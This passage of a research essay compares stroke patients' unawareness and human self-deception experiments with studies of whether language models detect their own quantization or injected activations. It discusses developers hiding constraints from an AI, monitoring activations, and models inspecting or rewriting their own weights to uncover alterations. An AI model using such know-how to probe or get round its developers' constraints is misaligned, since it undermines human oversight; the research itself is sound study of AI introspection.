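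Rehabilitation can even make patients look less aware. *Assessing Anosognosia in Apraxia of Common Tool-Use With the VATA-NAT* reports that when patients took tests of awareness at two points during rehabilitation, more of them counted as unaware the second time, including on the test about movement. The researchers suggest that patients knew they were improving but overestimated by how much, and that encouragement from therapists added to this. If so, the new evidence patients received about their abilities misled them.

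### Whether better reasoning helps

There is little sign that the patients who think best are the first to recover awareness. They should be if patients could reason their way out of unawareness. Vocat and colleagues gave their patients several short tests of thinking a week after the stroke. Unawareness had no detectable relation to how well patients sorted shapes by different rules, how many words they could list in a minute or how many digits they could repeat.

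Patients who did worse on a brief test of general mental function were more likely to be unaware of their paralysis, with a correlation of 0.48. Within that test, unawareness was related to poor orientation (0.57) and to trouble remembering three words for five minutes (0.36), but not to poor arithmetic. Awareness seems to depend on whether a patient can keep track of where she is and what has just happened. Based on the word game in the previous section, it also seems to depend on a narrower ability to drop a guess when new evidence rules it out.

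Patients can also use good reasoning to defend the false belief. Shreeve describes a 74-year-old patient who insisted to Bisiach that his own left hand belonged to the doctor. Bisiach held the paralysed hand between his own and asked whether the patient had ever seen a man with three hands. The patient replied that a hand is the end of an arm and that "since you have three arms, it follows that you must have three hands." His logic was valid, but the false premise came from a part of his mind that argument didn't reach. Azouvi and Peskine say that such beliefs often survive both logical argument and plain contradiction.

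Patients who recovered awareness of their paralysis had usually gained a different view of the arm, such as from a video, or regained the use of a process that the stroke had disrupted, such as the sense of limb position. Sometimes another person had helped them review a failure while they still remembered it. In the first weeks, it is hard to tell whether healing or better evidence restored awareness, because both occur at the same time. Video replay is the best way to separate them, because the brain does not have time to heal while the patient watches.

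A much better reasoner might still have worked out that they were paralysed. The tests were simple enough to give at a bedside, the researchers had excluded very confused patients, and the remaining patients differed little in reasoning ability compared with the gap between an early chatbot and a current one. Video replay is a more direct comparison, because a chatbot that reads a transcript of its own failed answers also sees its behaviour from outside and after the event. It can do this without any change to its weights.

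## Experiments on people who deceive themselves

People without brain damage can also overlook unwelcome facts about themselves. Philosophers and psychologists call it *self-deception* when someone keeps believing something against strong evidence because they want it to be true. The idea is puzzling. To hide a birthday present from a child, a parent has to know what the present is and where the child might look. Someone hiding a fact from themselves would need the same kind of knowledge, and having it should make the hiding fail.

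*Self-Deception*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two paradoxes. The static paradox is how a person can believe something and its opposite at once. The dynamic paradox is how a person can carry out a plan to deceive herself when she knows the plan. Both matter for an AI built not to notice its constraints. If part of the AI has to represent a constraint in order to hide it, a more capable version might find that representation.

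### Whether the mind needs a censor

Sigmund Freud proposed that a censor in the mind keeps unwelcome wishes out of consciousness. Jean-Paul Sartre objected in 1943 that the censor lets most thoughts through, so it must be able to tell which ones to stop. And when an analyst's questions get close to the truth, the patient changes the subject or misses appointments, so something in the patient must register how close the analyst has come. Sartre concluded that the censor knows the hidden truth and also hides the fact that it knows. The censor is then deceiving itself, and the puzzle has only moved to a smaller part of the mind. According to the psychologist Simon Boag, Freud rejected the idea of several knowers in one head and suggested that a single consciousness turns to one group of ideas and then to another.

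Sartre was right that anything that blocks thoughts selectively must be able to detect the thoughts it blocks. His further claim, that detecting them amounts to conscious knowledge, is less convincing. A spam filter that deletes every message containing the word "lottery" has to store that word, but it has no beliefs about lotteries. A censor therefore needs some trace of the forbidden thought, but the rest of the mind may be unable to read that trace. The suppressor in Soares's story was this kind of censor, and the AI discovered it through the gaps it left.

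In the 1980s the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a person can hold contradictory beliefs without a censor, because a mind can have internal boundaries that keep the beliefs apart. Suppose a man has good reason to think he will fail his driving test. The thought frightens him, so he dwells on every sign that he will pass until he believes he will. On Davidson's account, the man still believes he will fail, and that belief sustains his belief that he will pass. Davidson also thought the man must be aware that the evidence is against him, since otherwise he would have no reason to weigh it unfairly.

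*Real self-deception* (Mele, 1997) argues that people can deceive themselves without hiding a true belief from themselves. In Mele's example, Sam has long had good reason to trust his wife, Sally, but she has started coming home late twice a week, and a friend has seen her at the theatre with a Mr. Jones. Sam reasons that a woman having an affair would avoid being seen in public, so he counts the theatre visit in her favour. He asks Sally for an explanation and accepts it. If he looks into the matter, he finds the reassuring evidence first. Sally is having an affair, but Sam never comes to believe it, because his wish that she be faithful affects what he notices and how he interprets it.

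Mele says four conditions are together enough for self-deception: the belief is false, a motive biases how the person treats the relevant evidence, this biased treatment causes the belief, and the evidence the person has supports the opposite conclusion. None requires a hidden belief or an intention to deceive.

In a 1987 experiment, Ziva Kunda asked 75 women and 86 men to read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a disease linked with breast cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the claim less convincing than women who consumed little. The difference between heavy and light consumers was much smaller among the men. When the article described only a mild danger, the women's caffeine consumption made no difference to how convincing they found it. Mele suggests that the heavy consumers may have searched harder for flaws or read less carefully. Either could leave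 them less convinced without their ever having accepted the claim.

William Talbott objected that bias is too selective to be unintentional. Mele discusses this with the example of Don, an academic who wrongly convinces himself that a journal had no good reason to reject his article. Before submitting it, Don had wanted just as much to believe that it was finished, and the evidence was about as good, yet he spent another week looking for mistakes. Motives alone don't seem to explain why he deceived himself only once. Mele answers that Don may have cared much more about not submitting a bad article than about not misjudging the referees, and people check more carefully when a mistake would be worse for them.

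Mele's account still needs something that reacts to unwelcome evidence. He describes a woman whose attention shifts whenever she begins to think about her husband's possible affair, because the thought is unpleasant. That unpleasantness is a kind of trace, but much cruder than the knowledge Sartre gave the censor. Developers might produce something similar by training an AI to pay little attention to a whole subject, with no record anywhere of the particular fact they wanted it to miss. The weakness is that the evidence remains available. Don rereads the referees' comments a few weeks later, when he cares less, and sees at once that they were right.

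In one of Mele's examples, the deceiver does know the truth. Ike, a forgetful prankster, writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class that day, knowing that he wasn't. Weeks later he reads the entry and believes it, because by then he has forgotten the truth. Mele thinks the case is too unusual to model ordinary self-deception, but it is a good model of what developers do when they leave a fact out of an AI's training. They know the fact, and the AI doesn't share their memory. Sartre's puzzle arises only if the system has to keep hiding the fact from itself while it runs.

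### Trying not to think of a white bear

If a mind does use a monitor to keep a thought out, the monitor may have side effects. In 1987 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues asked students to say their thoughts aloud for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they thought of one. On average, they thought of the bear more than once a minute. When the researchers then asked them to think about the bear, they did so more often than students who had been free to think about it from the start.

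Wegner explained this with two mental processes. One takes effort and looks for something else to think about. The other checks whether the bear has come back, which requires keeping some representation of a bear ready. When people are tired or busy, the first process weakens while the second continues, so the forbidden thought should become more likely than if they had never tried to suppress it. In 1992 Wegner and Ralph Erber found this effect in a word-association experiment. Under time pressure, people trying to suppress a word gave it as an answer more often than people trying to concentrate on it.

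A 2020 review of such experiments by Deming Wang and colleagues supported both effects, but found the increase during suppression only when people had another mental task to do. Other experiments found the opposite. In 2001 Michael Anderson and Collin Green had people learn pairs of words, then look at the first word of some pairs while keeping the second out of mind. After many repetitions, people remembered fewer of the words they had kept out of mind. Some laboratories could not reproduce this result, but if it is right, practised suppression can weaken the trace.

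The researchers told participants what to suppress, so the results test Sartre's claim that a censor must represent its target, not whether people can be unaware of having a censor. In human brains, checking for a forbidden idea also seems to use the same memory as ordinary thought, but a separate program that monitors an AI's activations could check for the idea without making it more active in the AI.

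### Denying one's own voice

Gur and Sackeim (1979), in *Self-deception*, tried to show that people can hold two contradictory beliefs. By their strict standard, a person must hold both beliefs at once and have a motive that explains why they are unaware of one of them. Participants listened to recordings of voices and said which were their own, while instruments measured their skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. Sometimes a participant denied that a voice was their own although their skin had reacted as it normally does when people recognise their own voice.

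To test for a motive, the researchers had some people experience failure beforehand and others success. Those who had failed were less likely to recognise their own voices, while those who had succeeded were more likely to mistake other people's voices for their own. Gur and Sackeim concluded that some of the mistakes were self-deception, presumably because people who have just failed would rather not be confronted with themselves.

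The skin reaction is good evidence of a trace, much like stroke patients' slowed responses to sentences about paralysis, but sweating is not the same as believing that the voice is one's own. Mele suggests that the body may react to a familiar voice at a lower threshold than the mind needs to recognise it. He also cites a later experiment by Douglas and Gibbins, in which people reacted similarly to the voices of acquaintances. The reaction may therefore have shown only that the voice was familiar, which is compatible with believing it was someone else's.

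A newer experiment, described in PsyPost's *Your body exhibits subtle physiological changes when you engage in self-deception*, has a similar problem. People sweated most when lying and least when telling the truth. Their reactions fell in between when they were unsure how well they had really performed. The researchers read these in-between reactions as an unconscious sign of deception, but they could just as well be a sign of uncertainty.

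### Cold water and a healthy heart

In the best-known experiment on self-deception, people changed their own behaviour and didn't admit it. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, asked 38 students to keep a forearm in very cold water for as long as they could bear, then to exercise, then to repeat the test. Between the two tests, half the students heard that people with healthy hearts tolerate the cold for longer after exercise, and half heard that they tolerate it for less time. Changing how long they held out couldn't improve their hearts, so a student who did it on purpose would only be faking a good result.

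Even so, 27 of the 38 changed their times in the direction that meant good health. Only nine said afterwards that they had tried to. Most of the students who denied trying concluded that their hearts were healthy, and most of those who admitted it did not. This makes sense, because a good test result is reassuring only to someone who doesn't believe they produced it deliberately.

Quattrone and Tversky thought that many students unconsciously believed they had changed their times on purpose. Mele accepts that the students were trying to change their times and that most of their denials were sincere, but he does not accept that they also held this unconscious belief. A wish for good news and the knowledge that a longer time would be good news are enough to explain the behaviour. People can act for a reason without believing, consciously or not, that it is their reason. Mele compares the students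 to a woman who goes to law school because she wants her parents' love but sincerely thinks that she just wants to be a lawyer.

If Mele is right, a motive in the students' brains caused the shift, but their brains stored no statement that it did. An investigator looking for a trace could find the motive and observe its effect, yet still not find a stored fact such as "I held on longer because of the heart test".

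The pain itself may have helped people deceive themselves, because most people think they can't control how much cold they can stand. Someone who pulls an arm out of the water after 40 seconds can't easily tell whether they did it because of the pain or because they decided to. In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) tested a general version of this explanation with four experiments where people tracked a dot on a screen. They argue that people can deceive themselves about what their own actions mean only when the situation is imprecise enough for an action to look like something that just happened to them. By the same reasoning, a constraint that slightly worsens an AI's answers should be easier for the AI to overlook than one that stops it from answering altogether.

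### Believing in a score earned by cheating

In *Temporal view of the costs and benefits of self-deception* (2011), Chance, Norton and colleagues gave some students a test with the answers printed on it. These students did better than a control group without the answers. They also predicted higher scores than the control group did for a later test that had no answers, although anyone who realised where the first score came from should have predicted a much lower score than their first. Mind Hacks' *Downsides of being a convincing liar* (2015) compares the inflation in their predictions to an extra ten points of IQ. In one experiment, students could earn money for accurate predictions. Those who had seen the answers still overestimated their scores and earned 20% less than the others.

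The payment makes it unlikely that they were only trying to look good, but the result doesn't prove that they were protecting their self-image. People who read a question and its answer together often feel that they knew the answer all along, and would make the same mistake even without a motive.

In 2015 the same four researchers tested how long the inflated belief lasts. They gave 71 people four tests of ten questions each and paid 25 cents for every correct answer. About half had the answers at the bottom of the first test, with an instruction that they could check their answers but should do their own work. They reported an average of 7.9 correct on that test, against 4.5 in the control group. Before each later test, they looked over the questions, could see that there were no answers on the page, and predicted their score. The control group's predictions were about right throughout.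 Among those who had seen the answers, the error came mainly from people whose responses to a personality questionnaire suggested a habit of self-deception:

| Test without answers | Average prediction | Average score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 6.58 | 4.84 | 1.74 |
| Third | 5.95 | 4.95 | 1.00 |
| Fourth | 5.74 | 5.11 | 0.63 |

Each honest score removed roughly 40% of the remaining error. The researchers concluded that the self-deception was gone by the fourth test because the last difference was not statistically significant. But with only 19 people in this group, a difference of 0.63 could easily be real, so it is safer to say that the belief was fading.

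Then the researchers gave 148 other people the same series of tests, but those in the answers group had the answers again on the third test. They had already overestimated themselves once and received an honest score, earned without the answers, on the second test. After seeing the answers again, they overestimated themselves on the fourth. The honest score had corrected one estimate, but they had not learned that scores earned with the answers don't measure ability. A stroke patient who admits a failed movement and then goes back to rating herself as capable makes a similar mistake, though the people in this experiment had healthy brains and needed only to see the answers again to repeat it.

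### Whether the cheating experiments can be trusted

Two of the four researchers, Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely, have since had other papers retracted because of unreliable data. Gino was accused in 2021 of fabricating data in at least four studies, which she denies, and Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered* (Simmons, 2024) compares the original data of one study with the published version and traces the changes that produced the result. *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial* (Chavez, 2026) reports that Gino lost all eight claims in her lawsuit against Harvard in November 2026. She has asked the judge to reconsider one of them (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

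The evidence about Ariely concerns a famous 2002 paper on deadlines. Uri, Joe and Leif (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, found that in one group of 20 people, 18 had a "twin" with exactly the same number of corrections on each of three tasks. They concluded that someone had tampered with the data or made it up. Ariely has said that the data can't be trusted and that he isn't sure how this happened. The journal retracted the paper in September 2026. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026) counts this as his second retraction, after a 2012 paper written with Gino, so neither of the papers on cheating and self-deception had been retracted by then.

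None of this is direct evidence against the self-deception papers, but it is a reason to ask who collected their data. The website Many Co-Authors publishes answers to this question from Gino's collaborators, without checking them. According to the site, Gino helped collect the data for three of the four experiments in the 2011 paper. For the 2015 paper, all three co-authors said she collected none. The 2011 results therefore deserve considerable doubt until somebody else confirms them. The 2015 results deserve less doubt, although Ariely is an author of both papers and the site has no information about whether anyone still has the 2015 data.

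*The Influence of Self-Control and Social Status on Self-Deception*, a 2018 paper by Chinese researchers, independently confirmed the basic effect. It used the same method with Chinese standardised tests and also found that people who had the answers became overconfident. At least two further papers from 2019 built on the method. These studies are not exact repetitions of the American experiments, and they provide less evidence about how quickly the effect fades and returns, which is the more useful finding here. The fading is to be expected in people who keep seeing their real scores. The return is more surprising, and the evidence for it comes from a single experiment with a small effect.

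### Deceiving oneself in order to deceive others

The biologist Robert Trivers suggested that evolution favoured self-deception because it makes people better liars. A person who believes her own story won't show the signs of knowing that she is lying, such as sweating, hesitating or avoiding eye contact. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, add that self-deception saves the mental effort of keeping track of both the truth and the lie. *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load* reports an experiment with 83 Chinese students that supported this second claim.

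Economists have tested the main claim by giving people an intelligence test and telling some of them that they could later earn money by persuading others that they had done well. The people who were told this became more confident in their results before they had met anyone to persuade. This is good evidence that having a reason to convince others can inflate what people believe about themselves, but it doesn't show that the tendency evolved for that purpose.

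Mele points out that the theory works better without a hidden true belief. In Gur and Sackeim's experiment, the supposed unconscious belief made people sweat, which is the kind of sign a liar needs to avoid. If evolution was selecting for convincing liars, it should have favoured people who never formed the true belief. Another objection is that people usually spot lies only slightly better than chance, so a liar may gain little by believing the lie. Defenders reply that detection rates may be low because self-deception works so well, or because laboratory lies have low stakes. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen argues that self-deception is probably a by-product of other useful features of the mind, such as the habit of attending to what we care about, and has no function of its own.

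The theory implies that a model that has never registered a constraint can deny it to users more convincingly than a model that knows about it and has learned to lie. Developers who built in that unawareness would then make their own deception harder to detect.

### Whether cleverer people see through themselves

Intelligence does not seem to be enough to expose self-deception. Mele cites a survey in which 94% of university professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. Only about half can be better than the typical colleague, so more than 40% must have been wrong.

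Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich studied this more carefully in 2012. They described several common errors of judgement to students, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate, and asked how likely they and other people were to make each one. Most rated themselves less prone to the errors than other people, a tendency known as the *bias blind spot*. The blind spot was no smaller, and if anything slightly larger, in students with higher test scores and more reflective habits of thought.

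The clever students may have been judging themselves accurately, since they may really make fewer errors than other people. But the researchers also gave the students problems that tempt people into these errors, and those with a small blind spot did no better on them. Knowing that you are as biased as everyone else evidently doesn't help much in avoiding the bias. The relation with intelligence was also weak. In 2015 Irene Scopelliti and colleagues developed a more reliable measure of the blind spot and found that it was largely separate from intelligence.

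Dan Kahan and colleagues made a stronger claim, that skill with numbers can make self-deception worse. They showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash improved | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The rash improved in 75% of the people who used the cream and in 84% of those who didn't, though the largest number in the table, 223, makes the cream seem to work. People who were good with numbers were more likely to get this right. Other participants saw the same figures labelled as the results of banning concealed handguns in some cities, with crime rising or falling, and their answers depended on their politics. Among those who were less good with numbers, people were about 25 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer if it favoured their political side than if it went against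 it. Among those who were best with numbers, the difference was about 45 points.

Kahan's explanation is much like Mele's account of Don. When the quick answer is welcome, a numerate person accepts it and stops. When it is unwelcome, she works out the percentages, which a less numerate person can't do. Her ability therefore makes her better at rejecting unwelcome answers.

Later studies have not supported the claim that numeracy makes this worse. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no relation between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large representative sample of Americans. In a Swedish experiment about the effects of taking in refugees, Thérèse Lind and colleagues found that people reasoned in favour of their own side, but more numerate people did so less. Even the original result may not be self-deception, because someone who has read a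 lot about gun laws has reasons to be suspicious of a table that contradicts what they have read, and to check the arithmetic twice.

Cleverer people therefore seem to be about as good as other people at noticing their own biases. However, these studies asked people to judge themselves from a questionnaire or a single table, without feedback. The people who had cheated on a test were no cleverer by the fourth test, but by then they had seen two scores they got without cheating, and most of their error had gone.

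## Compressed language models that cannot tell they are compressed

A language model can also have an impairment that nobody has told it about. *Quantization*, which compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, can cause one. In October 2026, Izawa and colleagues used quantization as a stand-in for brain damage and tested whether compressed models notice the impairment.

A 16-bit weight can take about 65,000 values, an 8-bit weight 256, and a 4-bit weight only 16. A model with 32 billion weights therefore takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 16 at 4 bits. The simplest method, *round-to-nearest*, divides the weights into groups, chooses a step size s for each group, and moves each weight w to the nearest multiple of s:

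w′ = s × round(w / s)

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.70. With 4 bits, the step size s is 0.70/7 = 0.1, so a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.30. With 8 bits, s is 0.70/127, or about 0.0055, and the same weight becomes 0.342. GPTQ and AWQ are more careful methods that use sample text to limit the damage from rounding. GPTQ adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to make up for each error, and AWQ protects the weights that matter most.

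Izawa and colleagues compressed four open models to 8 and 4 bits with all three methods. The damage at 4 bits varied a great deal, as the changes in score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, illustrate:

| Model | Score at 16 bits | Change with GPTQ | Change with AWQ | Change with round-to-nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.6 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0 | −4.3 | −4.1 | −6.5 |
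| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2 | −2.8 | −25.5 | −4.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.1 | −1.3 | −2.5 | −43.3 |

At 8 bits, scores hardly changed, except for Gemma's, which fell 18.8 points with AWQ. Most of these models were therefore far less impaired than someone with a paralysed arm, and some had almost no deficit to notice.

### What the models report

The researchers asked each model whether anything had modified it, whether its weights were quantized, and whether each weight had 16, 8 or 4 bits. They used 240 versions of each question and varied the order of the options, since models often favour an option because of its position. In the first two questions, they told the model that both answers were equally likely.

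The 8-bit models answered much like the 16-bit originals, which were also unreliable. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B said more often that it was quantized, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B barely changed, and the answers varied widely between compression methods. Izawa and colleagues attribute these shifts to severe loss of performance rather than awareness. That explanation doesn't fit Qwen3-8B well, since its performance fell by only about one point on average. Rounding the weights may instead have happened to make one answer more likely, without the model detecting that it was compressed.

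Poon and Xu (2025) had earlier reached the opposite conclusion in *Building Self-Awareness of LLMs Over Weight Quantization*. They reported that many models could accurately detect their own compression, especially when the prompt included reference examples. Izawa and colleagues object that the examples gave away the labels and that Poon and Xu did not compare the results with guessing.

Video replay had helped some stroke patients, so Izawa and colleagues also showed each model one of its own answers to an exam question before asking about its condition. This made no consistent difference.

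### A trace in the activations but hardly any in the text

A compressed model's text may not reveal its compression as clearly as the video shows a patient that their arm doesn't move. To test this, the researchers gave the 16-bit version of each model answers written by the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions, and trained a probe on its activations to identify which version wrote each answer. The probe was right just under 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. For Gemma, it recognised 48% of the 4-bit answers but only 30% of the 8-bit ones.

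Other classifiers do no better. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tested whether customers could catch a company secretly serving a compressed model. Its classifiers had an accuracy near 50% when choosing between an original and an 8-bit version, although the same kind of classifier can tell different models apart about 98% of the time. The models' failure to tell from their own text that they are compressed is therefore not much like anosognosia, where a healthy observer can see the problem that the patient misses.

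The models' activations did carry a trace of the compression. The researchers gave identical prompts to the 16-bit, 8-bit and GPTQ 4-bit versions and trained a probe on the activations at the last token to detect compression. The probe's accuracy was at chance before the first compressed layer, almost perfect immediately after it, and above 80% through the last layer. Accuracy was just as high when the researchers scaled all the activation vectors to the same length, so the trace is mainly in the vectors' direction.

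This is strong evidence that compression leaves a trace in the activations, but the trace need not represent damage. Rounding changes a fixed set of weights in a fixed way, so it should push the activations for any given token in a consistent direction. The probe only had to distinguish three known sets of weights, and it could do that from these shifts alone, just as someone can tell three pianos apart by their sound without knowing which is out of tune.

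A trace like this can exist even if the model has learned nothing about itself. Rubin and colleagues found in their experiment with altered sentences that a probe could locate the alteration 37% of the time in a network with random weights, compared with 11% for guessing. Early in pretraining, the probe reached 98%, while the model's own answers stayed at chance until it later learned to report the location.

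### Learning to judge text by comparison

Izawa and colleagues next trained the 16-bit models to recognise compression in text. The trained models named the right number of bits only 35% to 39% of the time when given a single answer. When given three answers to the same question, one from each version, they picked the answer from the version with the requested number of bits 61% to 63% of the time.

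Nearly all of that improvement came from the 4-bit answers, which the models identified more than 85% of the time. Their accuracy at telling 8-bit from 16-bit answers was still close to chance. A model that always recognised the 4-bit answer and guessed between the other two would score (100 + 50 + 50)/3 = 67%, so the trained models were close to the highest score possible without telling 8 bits from 16.

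The models could therefore learn to recognize a degraded answer next to a better one, but a compressed model in ordinary use has only its own answers. To compare them with better ones, it would need answers from an uncompressed copy or a record of its own work from before compression.

Tests on models' activations show a similar contrast. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activations during one of two sentences and asked the model which one. All eight models they tested, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B, were right about 80% of the time or more once the disturbance was strong enough. But Llama did much worse when it saw only one sentence and had to say whether it had been disturbed. Quantization affects every token of every prompt, so a compressed model has no normal sentence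 to compare with. Soares's fictional AI discovered its suppressor because the same problem stalled in one format but not in another, and a compressed model has no such contrast.

### An adapter that learns fingerprints

The probe read the trace from outside the model. To see whether a model could learn to read it, Izawa and colleagues trained one adapter to work with all three versions. Their method extends *introspection adapters*, which other researchers use to make models report habits learned in training. All three versions received exactly the same prompts, so the text couldn't reveal which version was running. In simplified form, the training minimised

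loss = −(log P₁₆ + log P₈ + log P₄) / 3

where P₁₆ is the probability that the 16-bit version gives to the answer "16-bit", and so on. If the three versions were identical, they would give identical answers to the same prompt, and the best they could do would be 1/3 for each answer, a loss of about 1.10. The loss can fall below that only if the adapter uses a difference between the versions.

Accuracy passed 90% within 600 training steps and reached 100%, including on 20 wordings of the question held out of training. When the researchers repeated the training on three identical 16-bit copies, accuracy stayed at chance. So the adapter was using a real difference in the activations, and the original models had failed because they had no mechanism for turning that difference into an answer.

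The readout worked only for a very narrow range of compression settings. When the researchers tested the adapter on other compression methods without more training, it labeled every 8-bit model made with AWQ or round-to-nearest as 16-bit. Accuracy also dropped sharply when they kept GPTQ but changed the group size from 128 weights to 64 or 256. Training on both GPTQ and AWQ didn't solve the problem. Izawa and colleagues conclude that each method leaves its own fingerprint and that the adapter had learned to match specific fingerprints to labels.

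The answers to the broader questions support this. After the training, the 8-bit and 4-bit models said far more often that they were quantized or modified, but so did the 16-bit models. The adapter had not given the models a general sense of being impaired, since a 16-bit model could correctly say that it ran at 16 bits in answer to one question and claim to be compressed in answer to another.

A broader readout may still be possible. The training offered only three answers and never rewarded the model for noticing something unfamiliar. Izawa and colleagues suggest teaching a model to recognise its undamaged state, so that it could treat any departure as a fault, but they did not test this. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), models trained to detect steering recognised up to 95.5% of vectors for concepts absent from training, with no false alarms, but their success with new types of vector depended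 on how closely these resembled the direction used in training. Two methods of compression were evidently too few to learn from, but training on many kinds of alteration might widen the range a model can detect.

### Whether compressed models misjudge their abilities

Patients with anosognosia are wrong about something as basic as what they can do. A comparable test for a compressed model is whether it stays confident in answers it no longer gets right. Asking it how many bits its weights have is a less similar test, because that is a little like asking a stroke patient which artery is blocked.

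*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) compared three models before and after compression on questions about well-known and obscure facts. Even mild compression, such as 4-bit GPTQ, made 22% to 35% of previously correct answers wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B, median confidence in these newly wrong answers was still about 0.4 to 0.6, although the original model answered only 26% of the questions correctly. The researchers had adjusted the confidence scores to match how often the model was right, so the overconfidence common in language models does not fully explain this result. Confidence in these answers may still have been lower than before compression, which would mean that the model had partly registered the loss.

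Other results are mixed. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), two very small models stayed confident in their chosen answers at 4 bits while their accuracy dropped. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.18 to 0.33 in the smaller model and from 0.24 to 0.28 in the larger one. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found slightly lower confidence at 4 bits in most cases. If confidence drops on the questions the model can no longer answer, this resembles the implicit knowledge of patients who react more slowly to sentences about paralysis. The drop is too small for a user to tell from it that the model has lost up to a third of what it knew.

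### A lost monitor and one that never developed

A patient's brain could detect a failed movement until the stroke damaged or disconnected that ability. Izawa and colleagues think that language models probably never had a comparable ability to monitor the state of their own weights.

Two of their results support this. The undamaged 16-bit models were also unreliable, so compression can't have destroyed a monitor that had been working well. And if the adapter had merely reconnected a general monitor, it should have worked on AWQ as well as GPTQ. There is also little reason for pretraining to produce such a monitor, since the weights have the same precision throughout and information about that precision doesn't help predict the next word. The models in the experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues do seem able to compare one part of their processing with another, but the compressed models lack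 a reference for normal processing, like a healthy brain's prediction of a movement.

Lifelong face blindness is a better human comparison than anosognosia. People with *developmental prosopagnosia* have great difficulty recognising faces despite having had no brain injury. Murray, Hills and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Hallmark Symptoms of Developmental Prosopagnosia for Non-Experts*, found that most realised they had the condition only as adults. *The hidden identity of faces* describes J, a 30-year-old woman who can't recognise her parents or her husband by their faces. For most of her life, she didn't know that people could be identified by their faces alone. Then she saw a talk show guest describe his face blindness and immediately knew she had it too.

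J worked out her condition by learning what other people can do and comparing it with her own experience, without recovering a lost ability or gaining a new sense. If a model never developed a monitor, its unawareness should last until someone trains a readout or the model gets enough outside information to work out its condition as J did. A damaged monitor, by contrast, may recover by itself, as it does in most patients within weeks.

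### What stronger models might notice

Izawa and colleagues tested models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. They acknowledge that reasoning might help, and that larger models or other architectures might behave differently. Each model also saw at most one of its own answers, whereas J had 30 years of experience to draw on, so the experiment is a poor test of whether a model could work out its condition from evidence.

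Studies of other alterations give some reason to think stronger models would be better at noticing compression. Lindsey found the most introspective awareness in the most capable Claude models he tested. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, tested six models with 1 to 26 billion parameters and found that larger models were generally better at detecting changes in their activations. But *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), which secretly changed words in the answers of 19 models as they wrote, found no clear relation between size and detection. Every model assigned lower probability to the text after the change, yet almost none reported tampering. When they mentioned the odd word, they explained it as a typo, a joke or the user's mistake. None of these studies used quantization, which is constant and may be harder to notice than a sudden change.

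A more capable model could also skip introspection and inspect its weights as data. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave models of four sizes damaged copies of themselves, with eight rows of one grid of weights replaced by random noise. The models could run code on the copy and test it, but were told only that some values were corrupt. The model with 27 billion parameters found the damaged grid and raised the copy's score on new mathematics problems from 0% to 33%. The models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters failed.

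In that experiment, an undamaged model did the search, and the researchers had told it there was something to find. Detecting quantization this way would be much easier than repairing the copy. A model with access to its own files could look up the format of its weights, or divide the file size by the number of weights. Most deployed models don't have that access. For an AI that can write and run code, withholding it may do more to keep the AI unaware that it is compressed than the lack of an internal monitor does.

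## Language models whose activations are altered while they work

A compressed model never runs in its original state, because compression changes its weights permanently. Steering instead adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, so developers can switch it on for one request and off for the next. Anthropic listed it among the possible methods for Fable's hidden limit. Steering also suits experiments, because researchers can alter a model without changing its input text, and they know exactly what they added.

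### Injecting a concept

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic designed the basic experiment, *concept injection*, which he describes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a vector for "bread", he records the model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for other words. He then tells the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its network, and asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. He adds the vector at one layer while the model reads the question and answers it, except on control trials, where he adds nothing.

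A model steered towards bread tends to mention bread, and could then infer from its own words that something had happened. Lindsey therefore counts a trial as a success only if the model reports an injected thought before it uses the word, and names the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the ordinary Claude models claimed to detect a thought.

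The models usually failed to detect weak injections. With very strong ones, the concept dominated their responses, and they described specks of dust or wrote nonsense. In one trial with the concept "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

Lindsey's prompt also gave the models a large hint, which a model in ordinary use does not get. When he asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept.

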